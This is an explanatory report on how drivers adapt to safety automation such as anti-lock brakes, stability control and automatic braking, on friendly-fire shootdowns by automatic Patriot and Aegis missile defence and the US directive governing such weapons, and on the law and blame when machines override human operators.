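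Random assignment and blinded observers make this better evidence than most studies of drivers. But the trial was barely large enough to detect the predicted benefit. Even if half of the 747 crashes had been expected in each group, two equally safe groups could easily have differed by 15% by chance. Taxi drivers may also adapt more than other drivers, because they drive all day, know their brakes well and earn more by arriving sooner.

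A study of 213 taxis on the way to Oslo airport found a similar change in behaviour. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road safety research centre, reports that taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead by 2.2 seconds on average, and taxis without them by 2.8 seconds. At 80 km/h, that is 49 metres instead of 62. The two groups drove at similar speeds, perhaps because traffic was too dense for drivers to choose their own speed. These taxis were not assigned to drivers at random, so the drivers in the two groups may have differed to begin with.

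### Anti-lock brakes in ordinary traffic

By 2009, US researchers had enough crash data to compare different types of crash. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, compared cars with and without anti-lock brakes from 1995 to 2007:

| Crashes involving passenger cars | All roads | Wet, snowy or icy roads |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal, car runs off the road | +9% | +34% |
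| Fatal, with a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | No change |
| Fatal, with another vehicle, driver at fault | −4% | −12% |
| All fatal crashes | −1% | +1% |
| All severities, with another vehicle, driver at fault | −17% | −37% |
| All crashes of all severities | −6% | −16% |

The brakes prevented many collisions with other vehicles but had almost no net effect on fatal crashes, because more cars ran off the road. Australian police data show a similar pattern.

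The increase in fatal run-off-road crashes with antilock brakes fell from 28% in the early 1990s to 9% in the later data. This decline fits better with drivers gradually learning to use the brakes than with bolder driving. Many people at first took the pedal's vibration for a fault and let go, or pumped the brakes as they had learned to do in older cars. Bolder driving could explain the extra crashes, since a driver who trusts the brakes may enter a bend too fast, but that effect should have persisted or grown as drivers got used to the brakes.

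Kahane and Dang could not explain the remaining increase. They mention that a driver who steers while braking on a wet road can start a skid that anti-lock brakes alone can't stop. If the front wheels had locked, the car would have kept going straight.

Direct observation of ordinary drivers gives little support to the idea that they compensated for anti-lock brakes by taking more risk. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) measured the speeds of passing cars from bridges over four Ohio highways and used the number plates to find out which had anti-lock brakes. Cars with the brakes were slightly faster at every site, but the difference was never significant. All four roads were divided highways, and the researchers observed them only in daylight, so the study provides little evidence about driving on country bends at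 night.

Many of these drivers had little to adapt to. In a related telephone survey, 18% of drivers didn't know whether their car had anti-lock brakes. In a test where a foam car suddenly moved into the road, 69% of drivers on dry pavement braked too gently to activate the anti-lock system. Part of the predicted benefit may therefore have been missing from the start.

TRL, a British transport research laboratory, found more crashes among women and older men who drove cars with anti-lock brakes. It suggested that the brakes' design kept some people from benefiting, perhaps because younger men can more easily press the pedal hard enough. General overconfidence would not obviously explain this difference by age and sex.

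Issues in Science and Technology concludes that drivers offset the whole benefit of antilock brakes by taking more risk. Part of its evidence is that insurance claims were equally frequent for 1991 models without antilock brakes and 1992 models with them. But the lack of a benefit doesn't show that drivers took more risk, because they may have misused the brakes, or engineers may have overestimated how much the brakes would help.

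### Partial and full compensation

In 1975 the American economist Sam Peltzman argued that people drive more boldly when safety features make doing so less dangerous. A driver who goes faster saves time but accepts more risk. If a device reduces the danger added by each extra kilometre per hour, the driver's best choice is a higher speed.

A simple model, which is not Peltzman's own, shows how this works. Suppose a driver chooses the speed *v* that minimises the cost of each kilometre,

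c/v + kLv⁴

where c is the value of the driver's time, L is the loss from a crash, and kv⁴ is the chance of a crash per kilometre. The best speed is

v = (c / 4kL)^(1/5)

A device that halves k raises this speed by about 15%. The chance of a crash is then 0.5 × 1.15⁴, or about 0.87, times what it was. The device would have halved the risk at the original speed, but it reduces the risk by only 13% because the driver uses most of the added safety to shorten the journey.

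The driver in the model knows exactly how well the device works and can go at any speed. Real drivers face traffic and speed limits, and they rarely know how much a device reduces their risk. If the modeled driver believed the device cut risk by only 10%, the best speed would rise by about 2%, and the real risk would still fall by 46%.

Peltzman concluded from American data that the safety standards of the late 1960s had not reduced road deaths overall. Later researchers disputed this, and *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on HIV prevention that discusses the history of the idea that protected people take more risk, calls his results erroneous. The idea can still be right even if he overestimated the effect.

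Wilde made a stronger claim in 1982, which he called risk homeostasis. He argued that people, like a thermostat, adjust their behaviour to keep risk at the level they are willing to accept. Under this theory, a device that makes driving safer has no lasting effect on risk unless it also changes the level they accept. Rewards for avoiding crashes might change that level, but better brakes would not.

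Partial compensation still leaves a net safety benefit. Suppose a device halves the risk per kilometre and bolder driving then raises it by 20%. The remaining risk is 0.5 × 1.2, or 60% of the original, a 40% reduction. For full compensation, bolder driving would have to double the risk. People can also use the benefit by travelling more. If the driver in this example also drove 10% further, total risk would fall by 34% instead of 40%.

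Drivers do compensate strongly in some experiments. *Risk homeostasis theory*, a simulation study, reports that, in some of their driving behaviour, participants more than compensated for a change in risk. However, the researchers had deliberately given them ways to do so, and a crash in a simulator has no real consequences. Full compensation outside the laboratory is hard to reconcile with the 37% drop in at-fault collisions with other vehicles on slippery roads.

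On a more modest view, people adapt only to changes they notice and can use. In a test-track experiment that Mazzae and colleagues describe, drivers who had practised hard braking with anti-lock brakes went faster than those without the brakes. Drivers who had only heard an explanation of the brakes did not go significantly faster. The Oslo taxi study also fits this view, because it found shorter following distances with anti-lock brakes but not with airbags, which a driver doesn't feel until a crash.

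### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control builds on anti-lock brakes. When a car starts to slide or spin, a computer brakes individual wheels to turn the car back toward where the driver is steering. It does this without the driver's approval, and according to NHTSA, the driver often doesn't notice.

Stability control had much larger measured benefits than anti-lock brakes. In 2007 NHTSA estimated that it reduced fatal run-off-road crashes by 36% in cars and 70% in light trucks and vans. A later NHTSA evaluation found that it reduced fatal crashes of all kinds by 23% in cars and 20% in light trucks and vans. Fatal crashes that began with a rollover fell by 56% in cars and 74% in light trucks and vans.

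If drivers had gradually offset the benefit by taking more risk, later estimates should have been lower. The estimated reduction in all fatal crashes rose from 14% in the earlier evaluation to 23% for cars, but fell from 28% to 20% for light trucks and vans. There is no clear sign that the benefit faded, although a few years may be too short to show it.

Stability control may have succeeded partly because drivers didn't notice it, but many drivers knew little about anti-lock brakes either. Stability control also depends less on what the driver does, because it corrects skids automatically. Anti-lock brakes help only when the driver brakes hard, and the driver must still steer correctly in a panic.

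### Warnings, lane centring and attention

The newest field studies concern partial automation, which steers and keeps a set distance from the car ahead while the driver supervises. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, recorded 29 people over four weeks. In the second half of the trial, drivers were more likely to look away, handle something else or take both hands off the wheel with the automation on than when driving manually. Two of the three groups did this more as they gained experience, while the third did it often from the start.

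The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023) followed 30 people for six to eight weeks and had less clear results. The drivers received more warnings from the system over time, which suggests that they supervised it less closely. They also spent more time on other tasks, but did so whether or not the automation was on, so they may just have become comfortable in the car. They used the automation less in demanding conditions, which is a sensible adaptation.

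*Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) examined every speeding ticket that police in Israel issued to private cars in 2018, covering 2.6 million cars of 6,318 models. Models with a warning for lane drifting, short following distance or nearby pedestrians had about 11 to 14% more tickets than comparable models without one. When the researchers took parking tickets into account, this association held only for models whose drivers tended to break other rules.

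This study is large, but it compares car models rather than the same drivers before and after they got a warning system. Cars with these systems are likely to be newer, and the Ohio study found that people drive newer cars faster regardless of their brakes. The 11 to 14% figure therefore probably overestimates the effect of the warnings. The change is also small in absolute terms, since the average car received about one speeding ticket every 20 years.

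University of Michigan researchers ran a more direct field test around 2010. They lent cars to 108 people for about six weeks and switched on collision and lane-drift warnings only after the first 12 days. With the warnings on, drivers drifted out of their lanes about half as often and did not spend more time on other tasks. But the share of time they spent less than a second behind the car ahead rose slightly, from 21% to 24%.

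Small differences in design can change how drivers respond. In a 1997 simulator study described by Issues in Science and Technology, the accelerator pedal became harder to press when a collision was less than four seconds away. Drivers spent less time very close to the car ahead and did not speed up. When the researchers added a second trigger, for following by less than one second, drivers went faster and followed closely more often. They may have found it hard to tell what the pedal was responding to.

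Older studies of adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance from the car ahead, found more serious effects. In a test-track experiment, 18 drivers had to brake when the car in front showed its brake lights. According to Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid, they braked within a safe time about a third less often with the cruise control on. In a simulator, four of 12 drivers hit the car ahead when the system failed. Both experiments were small, but they tested the moment when a driver has to take over again, which rarely comes up in ordinary driving.

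### Occasional and constant help

Drivers feel automatic emergency braking much less often than they feel these systems. Lane centring works for hours at a time, so drivers soon learn that the system works well and that they can look at a phone with no immediate penalty. The computer may not make an emergency stop for years. Drivers would also gain little by depending on it, because they would have to put up with violent braking at the last moment. Inagaki's doubt that drivers would rely on an emergency brake is therefore reasonable.

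Drivers can still adapt to a system they have never felt working. Some owners of anti-lock brakes said in the telephone survey that the brakes let them follow other cars more closely, and advertising could encourage similar beliefs about automatic braking. The collision warnings that come before the braking are also much more frequent than the braking itself, so drivers have more chances to learn to wait for them.

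Many cars now combine lane centring with emergency braking. If lane centring makes a driver less attentive, emergency braking may prevent some of the resulting crashes. A study that looked only at cars with both systems could then credit the braking with preventing crashes that lane centring had made more likely.

### Measuring adaptation to emergency braking

Cars with automatic emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without it. These figures come from ordinary traffic, so they already include the effects of any closer following or inattention. If the comparisons are sound, drivers have not fully cancelled the benefit for this type of crash by taking more risk.

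But protected drivers could still be having more crashes of other types. Studies that use a second type of crash for comparison can miss such a change. Suppose the braking itself halves rear-end crashes, while bolder driving raises crashes of every type by 10%. Rear-end crashes fall to 55% of their former number and the comparison crashes rise to 110%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.5, so the study reports a 50% reduction in rear-end crashes when the real reduction is 45%, and it misses the increase in other crashes.

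A randomised trial like the one in Munich would measure this better. A company with a large fleet could randomly assign drivers to cars that differ only in whether they have automatic braking, then record speed, following distance and glances away from the road for at least a year. The researchers could also vary what they tell drivers about the system, to separate the effect of believing in it from the effect of feeling it work. Withholding a system known to prevent crashes raises an ethical problem, so they might have to compare a standard version with an improved one.

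Changes in behaviour would be much easier to detect than changes in crashes. Suppose drivers follow the car ahead by 2 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds between drivers. A trial with about 400 drivers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1-second difference in the average. To have the same chance of detecting a 10% rise in the crashes that braking can't prevent, it would need about 1,650 such crashes in the group without the system. At four such crashes per 100 cars a year, each group would need about 41,000 cars for a year.

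Few companies have that many cars, but carmakers and insurers have access to data on that scale. They could follow drivers before and after they switch from a car without automatic braking to one with it, and count every type of crash per kilometre driven. They would also need a comparison group who switched to an equally new car without the system, but such cars are becoming hard to find as automatic braking becomes standard.

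## Missile defence systems that fire automatically

Military commanders let missile defence systems fire by themselves because some missiles arrive too fast for a crew to approve each shot. But a system that mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile can kill people many kilometres away who had no part in the decision and no way to stop it, whereas a driver can usually override a car that brakes or steers by mistake.

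### How much time a ship has

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves, so the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is fairly close. The radar can first detect it at a distance in kilometres of about

4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 27.6 km. At 700 metres per second, roughly twice the speed of sound, the missile would hit the ship 39 seconds later.

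The crew gets only part of that time. Suppose the computer needs 8 seconds to establish the missile's track, the ship must stop the missile at least 5 km away, and its interceptors average 800 metres per second. The missile gets within 5 km after 32 seconds, and an interceptor takes 6 seconds to reach that point. The ship must therefore fire within 26 seconds, which leaves the crew 18 seconds to decide.

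To allow time for a second shot if the first misses, including 3 seconds to check the result, the ship has to launch the first interceptor within 8.7 seconds. This leaves the crew 0.7 seconds to decide. Against a slower missile flying at 300 metres per second, the crew would have about 48 seconds.

A saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive together, can overwhelm a crew that would have time to judge one missile. An operator who takes 6 seconds to judge each missile needs 24 seconds for four, which is more than the 18 seconds available for a single shot at each.

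### Modes of Aegis and Patriot

The US Navy's Aegis system has a manual mode, in which the crew picks the target and orders the engagement, and two automatic modes. One automatic mode needs an operator to press the fire button, and the other is fully automatic and fires by itself. Writers name these modes differently. Parasuraman and colleagues used "automatic special" for the mode with the fire button, while some later writers use "auto-special" for the fully automatic mode.

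The ship's commander chooses the mode, and firing rules set in advance can cover a target's speed, height and course. The crew can still halt the fully automatic mode, so it formally resembles level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but it is effectively level 7 if they have less than a second to do so.

The US Army's ground-based Patriot system has a manual mode, in which an operator must order each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the computer launches interceptors unless an operator stops it. The crew selects the mode under orders from higher headquarters.

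During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew left their battery on automatic while they took cover, and the battery wrongly identified an American F-16 as hostile, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The pilot, believing an enemy radar had targeted him, fired at the battery and damaged its radar, but nobody was hurt.

An Army briefing after the war recommended operating Patriot manually. It also urged commanders to avoid "autonomous fire units", but that term probably meant batteries cut off from their headquarters, not batteries that fire by themselves.

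### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight towards the crew. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

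The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile based on its flight path and lack of reply. The criteria were broad enough to cover many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and an aircraft starting its descent could meet them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The identification check failed on both sides. The Tornado's transponder had a fault the crew didn't know about, most likely a loss of power. The battery could send an encrypted query but had not loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power might not have answered the simpler query either.

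The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. This crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

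The American investigation put more weight on the transponder. It found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British findings are more useful for preventing another shootdown, because transponders will sometimes fail and a safe system has to allow for that.

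### The US Navy F/A-18

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how three groups of operators mistook his jet for a missile. One battery identified it as an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending.

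The matching reports made all three groups more confident. The command centre ordered the launch, and the second battery fired two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers violated the procedures for preparing to launch, but the public summary gave no details. White saw the missiles launch and tried to evade them, but according to his father they hit in less than ten seconds.

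When two batteries agree that a target is a missile, their agreement is strong evidence only if they make errors independently. Suppose each battery misidentifies one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as a missile. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about one aircraft in a million. If half of the first battery's errors have a cause that also produces an error in the second, both will be wrong about one in 2,000.

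The public summary did not explain the misidentification. CBS-11 News (2004) reported evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. If so, the batteries may have shared a fault, much as the frozen sensors on the Lufthansa A321 did.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes, based on evidence from other sensors, and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

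Claims about Patriot deserve some caution, because the Army and the manufacturer also claimed success rates of up to 80% in the 1991 Gulf War. According to NBC News, congressional auditors later credited it with successes against no more than four of 47 missiles. The 2003 record is more convincing because evidence from other sensors supports it.

Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days, and Patriots shot down two of the aircraft. That is one flight in about 20,500, but two of the 11 targets in these accounts were friendly aircraft. As with emergency braking, even a low error rate can produce a large share of false activations when real emergencies are rare.

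The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly. Exercises had already shown the problem, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

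In December 2004, the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* listed changes to Patriot, including satellite radio links for battalion command posts, better classification software and revised tactics. It did not mention giving operators more control. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended checking each aircraft's transponder after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every way the transponder could fail.

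### When a veto is empty

People gave the order to fire in both shootdowns. These cases are therefore better evidence that human approval can fail than that fully automatic firing is dangerous. A right of veto has much the same weakness, because it stops a mistaken launch only if three things happen:

P(mistake stopped) = P(operator has time) × P(evidence reveals the mistake | time) × P(operator acts on it | evidence)

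If these probabilities are 90%, 10% and 50%, the veto stops only 4.5% of mistaken launches. Giving the operator unlimited time would raise this to 5%. A data link that revealed the mistake 60% of the time, instead of 10%, would raise it to 27%.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had time to decide, but little information independent of the computer that had mistaken the aircraft for a missile. They also believed the missile was coming at them, and if they had been right, holding fire could have killed them. By contrast, a ship's crew with 0.7 seconds to respond would not have time to use even perfect information.

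Operators can also make mistakes when their systems give them good information. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

Stress and mistaken identity remain a problem. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many contributing problems, some of them systemic, and reports that a Houthi attack that came earlier than the crew expected had added to the stress.

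### The exception in Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Designers must ensure that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the weapon uses force. Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

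The directive exempts a defensive system from this senior review if an operator supervises it and it engages materiel targets "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The system must also protect a staffed installation or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft. Exempted systems still have to meet the directive's requirements for testing and human judgement.

The directive does not explain this exception, but its conditions suggest the reasons. People may die if the system does not fire, there is little time to ask permission, and the intended target is an object close to what the system is defending. But a crewed aircraft is also materiel, so the restriction on targets does not remove the danger of another shootdown like the Tornado's.

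Supervision means operators can stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. A crew with less than a second to react could hardly do that for the first shot, but they might still limit the total harm by switching the system off before it repeated the mistake.

The 2012 version made exceptions only for static defence of crewed installations and onboard defence of crewed platforms. The 2023 version adds networked defence, in which the weapon may be somewhere other than the place it protects. It also adds a separate exception for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and this one doesn't require a time-critical or saturation attack. The argument for it is much weaker, because only equipment may be lost if the system holds fire.

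A presidential memo in June 2026 required an updated directive, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* gives the deadline as 90 days, which would have ended in early September. No replacement appears to be public, so the 2023 version is probably still in force.

### Objections to automatic defence

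The military case for automatic fire is that waiting for a person can also kill people. Suppose careful human checks would have prevented both Patriot shootdowns but let through 10% of the missiles. In 2003, about one missile would have got through, and it might have hit nothing or killed more people than the two shootdowns did. In a war with 200 missiles, 20 would get through. Commanders can reduce both risks by keeping the system manual when friendly aircraft are numerous and missiles are rare, then switching to automatic during a heavy attack. This form of situation-adaptive autonomy depends on recognising the attack early enough to switch.

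The International Committee of the Red Cross objects that people who activate an autonomous weapon do not choose its exact target or the moment it fires. In 2021 it called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and for limits on the targets, duration and area of all others. Supporters of automatic missile defence can reply that it targets objects rather than people, and operates briefly and close to what it protects. This reply is convincing for a warship under missile attack in empty sea, but less so near busy air routes, where a mistake could destroy an airliner.

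The Red Cross also wants people to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene in time. Where that is impossible, militaries reply that the commander has already exercised judgement by choosing the mode and the conditions for firing. That judgement is useful only if the conditions suit the situation that arises. In the Tornado case, the criteria people had set in advance were too broad.

Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive lists many ways autonomous weapons can fail, including coding errors, jamming and decoys. In a joint review, the organisation and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic argued that the directive could make it easier to develop such weapons instead of controlling them. The directive requires realistic testing against these failures and requires the risk of mistaken attacks to be reduced to an acceptable level, not to zero. This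 standard is reasonable for a ship's last defence, but the wider exceptions of 2023 give some support to the critics.

The US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. If that statement is meant to cover Aegis, it can be true only if the system's fully automatic mode is never used or the mode's fixed rules do not count as AI.

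The need for speed is a weaker reason to automate attack than defence. A ship's crew cannot choose when an incoming missile will arrive, but a force planning a strike can often wait while someone checks the target.

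## Law and blame when the machine overrides the operator

Directive 3000.09 sets out when a missile defence system may fire by itself. The older rules for drivers and pilots assume that a person is always in command. Lawmakers have since allowed machines to intervene, often on condition that the person can override them. A person has little chance to override a machine that acts in under a second, but may still be blamed for what it does.

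### The driver's duty of control

The United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic*, agreed in Vienna in 1968, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Under Article 8(5), drivers must be able to control their vehicles at all times, and under Article 13(1), they must always be able to perform any manoeuvre required of them.

Read strictly, these articles ruled out automatic braking. In 2011 Inagaki judged that warnings were fully compatible with the Convention, because the driver decides whether to act on them, but that automatic action was not fully compatible. Inagaki and Sheridan agreed that a machine may not choose and carry out an action on its own if a human must always be in control. But they thought safety required automatic action anyway, because in their model it prevented crashes that warnings did not.

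In January 2014 five European governments proposed an amendment to allow systems that control a vehicle in the driver's place, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Consistency between the Convention on Road Traffic (1968) and Vehicle Technical Regulations* (2014). Two months later there was still no agreement. *Regulatory challenges for the introduction of automated driving* (Pesut, 2014) lists the options a UN working party had discussed, including changing nothing, referring to the technical rules for vehicles and defining "driver assistance systems".

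The amendment dates from 23 March 2016 in the British government's consolidated text, *Convention on Road Traffic as amended* (2018). A system that influences how a vehicle is driven is now compatible with the driver's duty of control on either of two grounds:

- it meets the international technical rules for vehicles
- the driver can override it or switch it off.

The first ground doesn't require an override. Anti-lock brakes release a wheel while the driver is still pressing the pedal, and most drivers can't switch them off, but they are lawful because they meet the technical rules. The Convention would therefore allow hard protection, which the driver can't override, if the technical rules allowed it. In practice, the UN regulations on emergency braking and steering both require an override, though an override helps the driver more when the system swerves by mistake than when it brakes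 by mistake.

A second amendment, accepted in January 2022, added Article 34bis. It counts a vehicle as having a driver while the vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with the relevant national and international rules. This applies to cars that drive themselves for whole stretches of road, while the 2016 amendment still covers a car that takes over for one second.

The United Nations lists 91 parties to the Convention. The United States and Japan are not among them, but both belong to an older 1949 convention with a similar duty of control. Norway joined with a reservation that frees it from Article 8(5). The Convention mainly binds governments, so a court deciding who pays for a crash will normally apply national law.

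### The pilot's final authority

US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break other flight rules as far as necessary. International Civil Aviation Organization rules also give the pilot in command final authority and make that pilot responsible even when someone else is at the controls.

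These rules were written to settle disputes between people, such as a captain and a copilot. They also work well when a machine only gives advice, as when US rules let a pilot depart from a controller's clearance to follow a TCAS advisory. They are harder to reconcile with the hard limits of an Airbus A320, which stop the pilot from pulling harder even in an emergency. The A320 is still legal because the rule on final authority governs how people operate aircraft, and separate certification rules cover their design.

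The certification rules contain a weaker version of the same principle. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, point out that equipment on large aircraft must let the crew intervene "in a manner appropriate to the task". A disconnect button is clearly appropriate for an autopilot that flies for hours, but a designer could argue that no manual intervention is appropriate when the machine takes control for only a second.

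Neogi and colleagues at NASA add that the certification rules implicitly treat the aircraft as the tool of a responsible pilot. When a machine has the authority to act but a person is responsible for the result, that person has to monitor the machine in addition to their other duties. The first 737 MAX pilots could not monitor MCAS properly because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

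Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system, with a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

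Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply directly to most of the machines in this debate. Cars and civil aircraft come under their own safety laws, and the Act only requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The Act also exempts purely military systems. Software that only follows fixed rules written by people falls outside its definition of AI, which probably excludes MCAS and a conventional reactor trip.

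The Act does cover AI safety components in the supply of electricity. Suppose such a system cuts off some districts within half a second to stop the whole grid from collapsing. An operator can't override the cut before it happens, and reversing it a second later might cause the collapse. Stopping the system may not be safe either, because a grid in trouble needs some intervention. The words "appropriate and proportionate" probably allow the designer to provide human control at other times, by letting operators set the conditions for a cut, disable the system beforehand and restore the power afterwards.

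No court has had to decide this, because the duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law known as the Omnibus, in force since 27 July, had postponed them. For the uses listed in the Act, such as electricity supply, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

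### Blaming a person who had no time

An operator may face legal charges for failing to interpret a situation, predict what would happen or act on it. But Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that it is wise to blame an operator who had no time to act, even if the operator understood everything correctly.

Comparing response time with available time gives a rough test of negligence, because a court normally asks whether a reasonably careful person would have done better. If drivers take a median of 1.25 seconds to start braking, with the same spread as in the earlier examples, only about 13% would brake before the car does when given only the 0.8 seconds of warning that the UN braking rule normally requires. It would make little sense to call the other 87% negligent.

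Lack of time excuses a driver only for the failure at the last second. A driver who was speeding, following too closely or looking at a phone helped cause that lack of time, and can fairly be blamed for it.

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the machine and the company behind it. Her cases include Three Mile Island and Air France 447, where public attention focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the design of the systems they were using.

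The Tempe crash partly fits her description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable but later charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber's design had left her as the only protection, but the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez and the company were therefore both at fault. Elish's term describes well how blame can end up with one person, but a court can't use it to decide how much blame that person deserves.

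### Liability for wrong and missed interventions

Manufacturers can also be liable for damages. In most US states, someone who claims a product's design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. This is usually easier after a wrong intervention than after a failure to intervene, because the machine's recorded data may show that nothing called for the action. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, where MCAS had acted on a false reading.

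When a machine fails to intervene, the claimant has to show that it should have acted, and the manufacturer can reply that braking was the driver's job. Carmakers have also argued that federal regulators deliberately left automatic braking optional, so nobody can sue over its absence. The Arizona Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Varela v. FCA US* (2022), a case in which a Jeep without automatic braking hit another car from behind and killed a child. The court let the family's claim go ahead but did not decide whether the Jeep was defective.

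In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, its driver assistance system, ran through a junction in Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring her companion. The driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. In 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on him and 33% on Tesla. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against the company, which contested the verdict. The override was meant to preserve the driver's authority, but a driver who wasn't looking at the road could trigger it by accident.

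If wrong interventions are easier to sue over than missed ones, manufacturers have a reason to make their systems intervene too rarely. Suppose a more sensitive setting would prevent 100 crashes and cause 5 equally bad ones. A manufacturer that pays for every crash its system causes, but for only 2% of those it fails to prevent, would pay for 5 crashes with the more sensitive setting and 2 with the less sensitive one. It would save money by choosing the less sensitive setting, even though that would lead to 95 more crashes.

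A new EU directive on product liability, which covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, should reduce this imbalance. A court can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. A carmaker also can't reduce an injured pedestrian's compensation because the driver also made a mistake, although it may try to recover part of the money from the driver. These rules make it harder for carmakers to avoid claims by blaming the driver, but they don't protect the driver from prosecution.

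### How people divide the blame

Awad and colleagues (2020) asked Americans to judge hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and each could be a human or a machine. In a wrong intervention, the main driver was on a safe course and the second swerved into the pedestrian. In a missed intervention, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second did nothing. Participants rated both drivers on scales from 0 to 100.

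After a wrong intervention, the driver who had made the mistake scored about 64 points higher than the other in the first study and 58 in the second. It made little difference whether that driver was a human or a machine. After a missed intervention, when both had made a mistake, the human got more of the blame in all five studies:

| Study | What participants read | Participants compared | Extra points for the human |
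|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short description | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2 | Short description | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3 | A choice between killing one person and killing five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4 | Realistic news report | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5 | Realistic news report, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

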